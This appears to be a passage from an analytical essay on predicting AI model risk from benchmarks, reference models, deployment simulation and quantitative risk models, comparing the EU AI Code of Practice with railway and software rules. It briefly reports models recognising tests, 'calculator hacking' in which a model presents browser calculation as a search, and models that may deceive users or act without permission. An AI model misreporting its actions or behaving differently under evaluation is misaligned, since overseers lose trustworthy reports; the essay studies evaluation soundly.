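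One remedy is to weight the test results by how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate in each category by how common that category is in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate speech. Self-harm requests make up about 0.05% of the conversations and hate speech requests about 0.14%, so the weighted figures are roughly 1 and 7 unsafe responses per 100,000 queries. Weighting widens the gap between the two categories from a factor of two to six.

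This assumes that real requests in a category are as likely to get a harmful response as the benchmark's prompts, but Angell and colleagues found that the probability sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude when another model reworded the requests without trying to trick anyone. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. Because wording can change the probability this much, even "people asking this question" is not a homogeneous class by Salmon's criterion.

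Another approach is to define the prompt distribution explicitly and limit claims to it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) generates random prompts by a fixed recipe based on the vocabulary of a separate language model. It keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, generates new ones close to those, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, a prompt kept through three rounds is in the most extreme thousandth of the original distribution. The method needs only a model's responses, so it also works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

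Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output, in some cases with as few as 200 prompts. The estimates varied substantially with both the recipe and the model. The researchers therefore treat each probability as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together, and warn against reading it as a rate in real use. Their figures can be used to compare models on equal terms, but a regulator can't use them to predict what will happen after release.

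OpenAI has come closest to testing a new model on the prompts it will face in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. This also solves much of the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated traffic as evaluations, almost the same share as for real traffic.

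Williams and colleagues used a simulation to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, then measured the rates after its release. They compared the forecasts with a simpler method, which assumed that the new model would behave exactly like its predecessor and so used a reference class with one member. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was not significantly better overall on the statistical test chosen in advance (p = 0.66).

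The simulation was more useful where the models differed. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The best argument for testing the new model is that nobody knows before release which behaviours will change, and relying on the old model works less well for those behaviours, where a good estimate matters most.

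Even so, the simulation's largest error was a roughly 20-fold underestimate. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated and the real software, especially in the tools available to the model. Using conversations from the old model's users would alone have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold.

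When a behaviour is fairly common and the model doesn't act differently under test, direct testing therefore removes the need to choose between classes of models. The evaluator no longer has to ask whether Y is more like other reasoning models or more like its developer's other products. A similar choice arises for prompts, since a user's message also belongs to many classes with different failure rates. But that problem is much easier to work on because there is far more data. Dividing 40 models by two attributes left two models in the narrowest class, whereas Williams and colleagues had about 1.3 million conversations to divide.

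The class of models still matters for rare behaviour. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. People send language models billions of queries a day, and a behaviour at that limit would occur about 5,000 times in every billion. Tests on a new model will reveal little about whether it has such a behaviour, so an evaluator will have to rely mostly on what is known about other models.

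## Reference models and risk models in practice

Companies and regulators already use some models' results in place of tests on others. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a written rule for this. The Code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

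### The EU rule on similar models

The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers only the most advanced models. A company has to assess each of these models for "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. Normally it must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, but it can skip these tests for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

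The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code came out, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, has received the report.
- The company knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. For another company's model, it assumes this only if the company has everything a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters.
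- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model has three conditions of its own:

- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On every relevant light-weight benchmark, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
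- The company knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The company must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model. Each comparison covers only one version of each model, so a version with weaker safeguards needs its own comparison.

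If a model qualifies, the company doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it after release or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the company also doesn't have to update that report every six months. It must still run its own evaluations, estimate the risks, report serious incidents and justify its use of the rule to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped.

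The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models in August 2026. In September its page on the Code still presented the July 2025 version and mentioned no revision. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any company has used the rule, because the justification goes to the AI Office and a model that qualifies doesn't need a public summary. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, included a section on such models in its template for companies' safety frameworks, but this doesn't show that any company has relied on the rule.

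### Whether an equal score means an equal risk

The rule is much more careful than inferring from thirty clean models that the next one is clean too. Its reference class has one member, which the company knows in detail, and the company has to defend line 3 of the four-line argument ("nothing relevant sets this model apart from the others") in writing. Outside evaluators are also scarce, and their time is probably better spent on a new flagship model than on a slightly smaller version of one they have already tested.

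The condition on scores is reasonable for harms that require skill. If one model could not help an amateur make a pathogen, a model that does worse on every relevant test probably couldn't either. But it is difficult to establish with lightweight benchmarks that a new model is no better than the old one. Suppose both models score 40% on 200 questions. At one-sided 95% confidence, the new model could still be up to 8 percentage points better on similar questions. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 13,000 questions, or fewer if both models tend to miss the same ones.

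Whether a model qualifies therefore depends heavily on the margin of error. With ten such benchmarks and no margin, a new model as capable as the reference would score no higher on all ten only about once in a thousand times, because it has an even chance of scoring higher on each benchmark by luck. Even with a margin of 8 points, which few people would call negligible, it would qualify only 60% of the time. A model that was 8 points better at everything would almost never qualify, but one that was 8 points better on a single benchmark and equal on the rest would qualify about 32% of the time. The condition is therefore much better at detecting general improvement than a gain in one dangerous skill.

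A score on a capability test provides little information about harms that depend on what a model tends to do. A less capable model could be more likely to deceive its users or to act without permission. The Code's condition on differences covers such tendencies, but only if the company knows about them. Models with the same architecture can also behave differently. The 100 copies of BERT had nearly identical test scores but very different results on harder questions.

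The first condition for the reference model also has a gap, because a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. Nobody has to show that its risks are acceptable, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to believe they aren't. This gap matters less over time, because a new model can benefit from it only by scoring no higher than the old one.

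A more serious problem is that the rule removes outside tests exactly when the company's own comparison is reassuring.

 

OpenAI's and AISI's scope tests ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders, which illustrates the danger. Astra is too capable to count as similar to Sol for cyber risks, so the rule would not have applied. But a company with a less capable model and an equally misleading test could qualify, and nobody outside the company would have to check.

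One remedy would be for outside evaluators to test a random sample of the models that qualify. Unlike the samples in most benchmark records, this one could be random. If the evaluators tested 30 models and found none riskier than its reference model, the usual 9.5% bound would apply to the share of qualifying models that are riskier than their reference models.

### Predecessors in system cards

Anthropic used a similar argument for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Its addendum to the Claude 4 system card rests on these premises:

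1. Claude Opus 4 had already gone through a comprehensive assessment.
2. Under the company's policy at the time, a new model needed another one only if it was "notably more capable". That meant a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective computing power on automated tests in risky domains, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.
3. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither criterion.

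Anthropic concluded that no further testing was necessary, although it ran some tests voluntarily and kept the same level of safeguards. The argument also needs the unstated premise that a gain below the threshold can't make an acceptable risk unacceptable. Whether this is true depends on how close Claude Opus 4 already was to a dangerous level, which can't be determined from the size of the gain alone.

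Anthropic's policy compared each new model with the last one that had gone through a *comprehensive* assessment, so a series of small gains would eventually trigger another comprehensive assessment. The EU Code doesn't directly address chains in which each model is compared with the one before it. A model that skipped the outside tests probably can't serve as the next reference, since it hasn't completed the full assessment. If it could, errors would accumulate. If each new model has a 95% chance of being no riskier than the last, and the steps are independent, the chance that this holds for all ten steps in a chain is about 60%.

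OpenAI's argument for o3-pro, which it released in June 2025, was shorter. The company referred readers to the system card for o3 because both products used the same underlying model. Sharing a model doesn't establish that the two products carry the same risk, even though this seems to be the ideal case for a reference model, with no new training to introduce a difference. OpenAI designed o3-pro to think for longer before answering, and extra computing power at that stage can make a model more capable. Samwald and colleagues list an increase in such computing power among the changes that can require a company to update its safety report.

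### From benchmark scores to probabilities of harm

A reference model can only show how another model compares with it. Estimating how much harm a model might cause requires a risk model, which traces the steps from a dangerous capability to actual damage and assigns numbers to them. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output.

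Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to get from a score to a probability:

1. Choose specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage if they all do.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI, using past incidents and expert review.
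4. Choose a relevant benchmark and rank its tasks by difficulty.
5. For about five of those tasks, ask experts what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve that task and nothing much harder.
6. Combine the answers by simulation to get a distribution of total harm.

The fifth step turns a score into a probability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of this step for one part of an attack on a large company, the creation of working malware. The researchers ranked the 40 hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. They raised it to between 30% and 35% for the models of early 2025, and to between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve the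 hardest puzzles.

An invented example shows how this affects the total. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, all the other steps together succeed 4% of the time, and a successful attack costs $10 million. With a 25% chance of creating the malware, 1% of attempts succeed and the expected damage is $50 million a year. With a 35% chance, the expected damage is $70 million. For a model that solves the hardest puzzles, it is $80 million at the low end of the experts' range and $130 million at the high end.

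That range comes from very few people. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. The experts also had only 15 minutes for each puzzle, including discussion.

### Where the class comes back in

The resulting curve is a general relation between scores and risk. Using it for a new model Y assumes that Y is similar in several ways to other models with the same score.

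The ranking of tasks assumes that a model that solves a hard task can also solve all the easier ones. The pilot study reports that exceptions were rare among the models tested so far. But if Y solves 22 of the 40 puzzles, it could have solved the 22 easiest, or missed several easy ones and solved some of the hardest. The curve uses only the hardest task solved, so it can overstate or understate the risk from a model with an unusual mix of skills.

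Papers also differ in how they decide which task is the hardest that a model can solve. The methodology paper asks experts to imagine a model that solves the task more than nine times out of ten. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and uses the hardest task that a model completes in a single attempt. A model that solves a task half the time has an even chance of passing that single attempt but falls well short of the methodology paper's standard.

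A larger assumption is that a model that does well on the benchmark will have other skills to match. The methodology paper encourages experts to infer what else a model could do if it could solve a given task. They can base this inference only on their experience of other models or on general knowledge of hacking. If Y's developer trained Y heavily on hacking puzzles, its score would exaggerate its wider abilities. The problem is most serious for steps that no benchmark covers. The cyber report found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so it estimates those steps from hacking benchmarks too.

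The report's estimate for the best AI of late 2025 combines results from two systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of tasks on Cybench, and an OpenAI coding agent achieved 12.5% on BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities. Combining them is a sensible way to estimate the threat to society, because attackers can use both systems, but it doesn't estimate the risk from releasing either one.

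For most scenarios, the cyber report replaces human experts with five experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated experts gave lower estimates of total risk than nine human experts did for the same scenario, and expressed less uncertainty. Because all five share one model's training and probably many of its mistakes, the effective number of experts could be close to one, so their lower uncertainty is not a reason to trust them more.

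The researchers tested part of the method by changing three of twelve baseline probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three changed values. That is encouraging, but three detections are few, and the test covered only the baseline probabilities, which assume no AI use. There is still no comparable check on the step from benchmark scores to real attacks. The human experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models.

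Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. The method's main value is that it makes assumptions explicit enough to dispute. Someone who thinks a hacking score shows nothing about phishing can change the estimate for that step and see how much the total changes. To apply the result to Y, an evaluator should replace the general estimates with results from tests of Y wherever possible, for example by measuring how much Y helps people with each step.

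### What railway and software engineers require

EU railway law has a rule much like the one for AI models. Under the common safety method for risk assessment, set out in its current form in a 2013 regulation, a company that makes a significant change to the railway may judge a hazard by comparison with a reference system. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval. Its functions, connections to other equipment, operating conditions and environment must also be similar to those of the system being assessed.

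The two rules diverge most in how they treat differences between the new system or model and its reference. A railway company has to show that the new system is at least as safe as the reference despite any differences. If it can't, it must find additional safety measures for those differences, using recognised standards or an explicit estimate of the risk. An AI company only has to know of no difference that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially. An unexplained difference therefore counts against a new railway system but may not count against a new AI model. The railway rule also requires an independent body to assess the company's use of the method and its conclusions, whereas the AI rule removes the outside evaluation.

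The first Ariane 5 flight, in June 1996, shows why operating conditions need to be similar. Engineers reused software that had worked well on the Ariane 4 rocket, but Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory and built up horizontal speed faster, which produced a number too large for the software to store. The main and backup guidance units ran the same software, so both failed, and the rocket broke up less than a minute into its flight.

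Software engineers have also studied cases where the conditions stay the same and the software changes. In 2020 Bev Littlewood, Kizito Salako, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao examined how far an old version's record can serve as evidence for a replacement that its developers believe is better. They combined the evidence about the old version with the assessor's confidence that the new one is an improvement, and looked for conclusions that hold even under pessimistic assumptions.

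A simple calculation shows why both parts matter. Suppose an assessor has confidence c that the old version's failure rate is at most p, and confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. If both are true, the new version's failure rate is also at most p. However the two beliefs are related,

confidence that the new version's failure rate is at most p ≥ c + φ − 1.

With c = 95% and φ = 80%, this guarantees only 75%. More testing of the old version can raise c towards 100%, but the guarantee can't rise above 80%. To get a higher guarantee, the assessor needs evidence about the new version or about how it differs from the old one.

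A good record for the old version can even reduce φ. Suppose the new version fails in 0.1% of uses, and the old version's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The chance that the new version is no worse is then 50%. If the old version runs 500 times without a failure, its rate is almost certainly 0.01%, and that chance falls below 1%. An assessor who decided in advance that the new version was probably an improvement, and then added the old version's excellent record, would be far too confident.

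Even a version's own record supports less than people tend to expect. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that if a program has run for some time without failing, and little else is known about it, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is only about 50%. Laplace's rule similarly implies that after n clean trials, the probability that the next n are all clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is close to one half when n is large. Each time a company replaces a model, the new version starts with no operating record.

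For ordinary software, engineers can often raise φ by finding which lines of code changed and retesting everything that depends on them. Further training can change parameters throughout an AI model, and developers have no comparable way to list how its behaviour changed. A railway company that couldn't identify how its new system differed from the old one would struggle to use the reference-system rule and would have to estimate the new system's risk directly.
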